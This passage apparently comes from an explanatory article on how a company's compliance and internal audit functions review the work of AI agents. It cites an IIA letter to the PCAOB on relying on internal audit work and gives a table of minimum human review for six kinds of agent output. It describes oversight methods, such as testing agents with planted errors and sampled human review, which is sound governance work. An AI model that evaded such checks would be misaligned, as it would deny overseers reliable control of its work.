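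A company could face high costs if its external auditors stopped relying on its internal audit work. The IIA's *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026), a letter to the PCAOB, cites a 2025 KPMG study in which most respondents spent more than 60% of their internal audit hours on work under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company reporting and controls. If external auditors can't use that work, the company may pay for some of the same tests twice.

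In the letter, the IIA complains that AS 2605 provides no framework for evaluating evidence that internal auditors produce with technology. It wants consistent criteria for AI-assisted work by internal and external auditors. That would help companies plan, though external auditors would still have to consider who controls the agent. The IIA has an interest in wider use of its members' work, but it accepts that "reliance is not delegation". Until the rules are clearer, internal audit should agree with the external auditor on what review is needed before reducing its own.

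### The least review for each output

The table shows the minimum review that these arguments support for six outputs. These minimums apply only if the agent has passed tests on the same kind of work and the company keeps testing it with planted errors. Without such tests, people in both lines should check every conclusion.

| Output | Second line: compliance | Third line: internal audit |
|---|---|---|
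| A matched invoice | No human check of each match; a small random sample every month | Sampled review from the original records |
| An alert closed as harmless | A person decides sanctions cases, previously reported customers and unfamiliar cases; sampled review of the rest | A person decides a sample again from the evidence and tests compliance's agent with planted alerts |
| A reported exception | A person checks it before the company acts against anyone or reports it outside the company | A person traces every exception to its evidence |
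| A conclusion that a control works | A compliance manager approves the test plan and conclusion; a person reviews a sample of the results | A supervisor approves the plan and conclusion; auditors check all exceptions and doubtful cases, and a random sample of passes |
| The cause and severity of a finding | A person confirms the cause with the staff involved and approves the rating | An auditor tests the cause independently of management and decides the severity |
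| An overall opinion | A senior compliance officer reviews the evidence on the main risks and approves the opinion | The chief audit executive forms the opinion from the evidence and can defend it to the board; the agent may draft the text |
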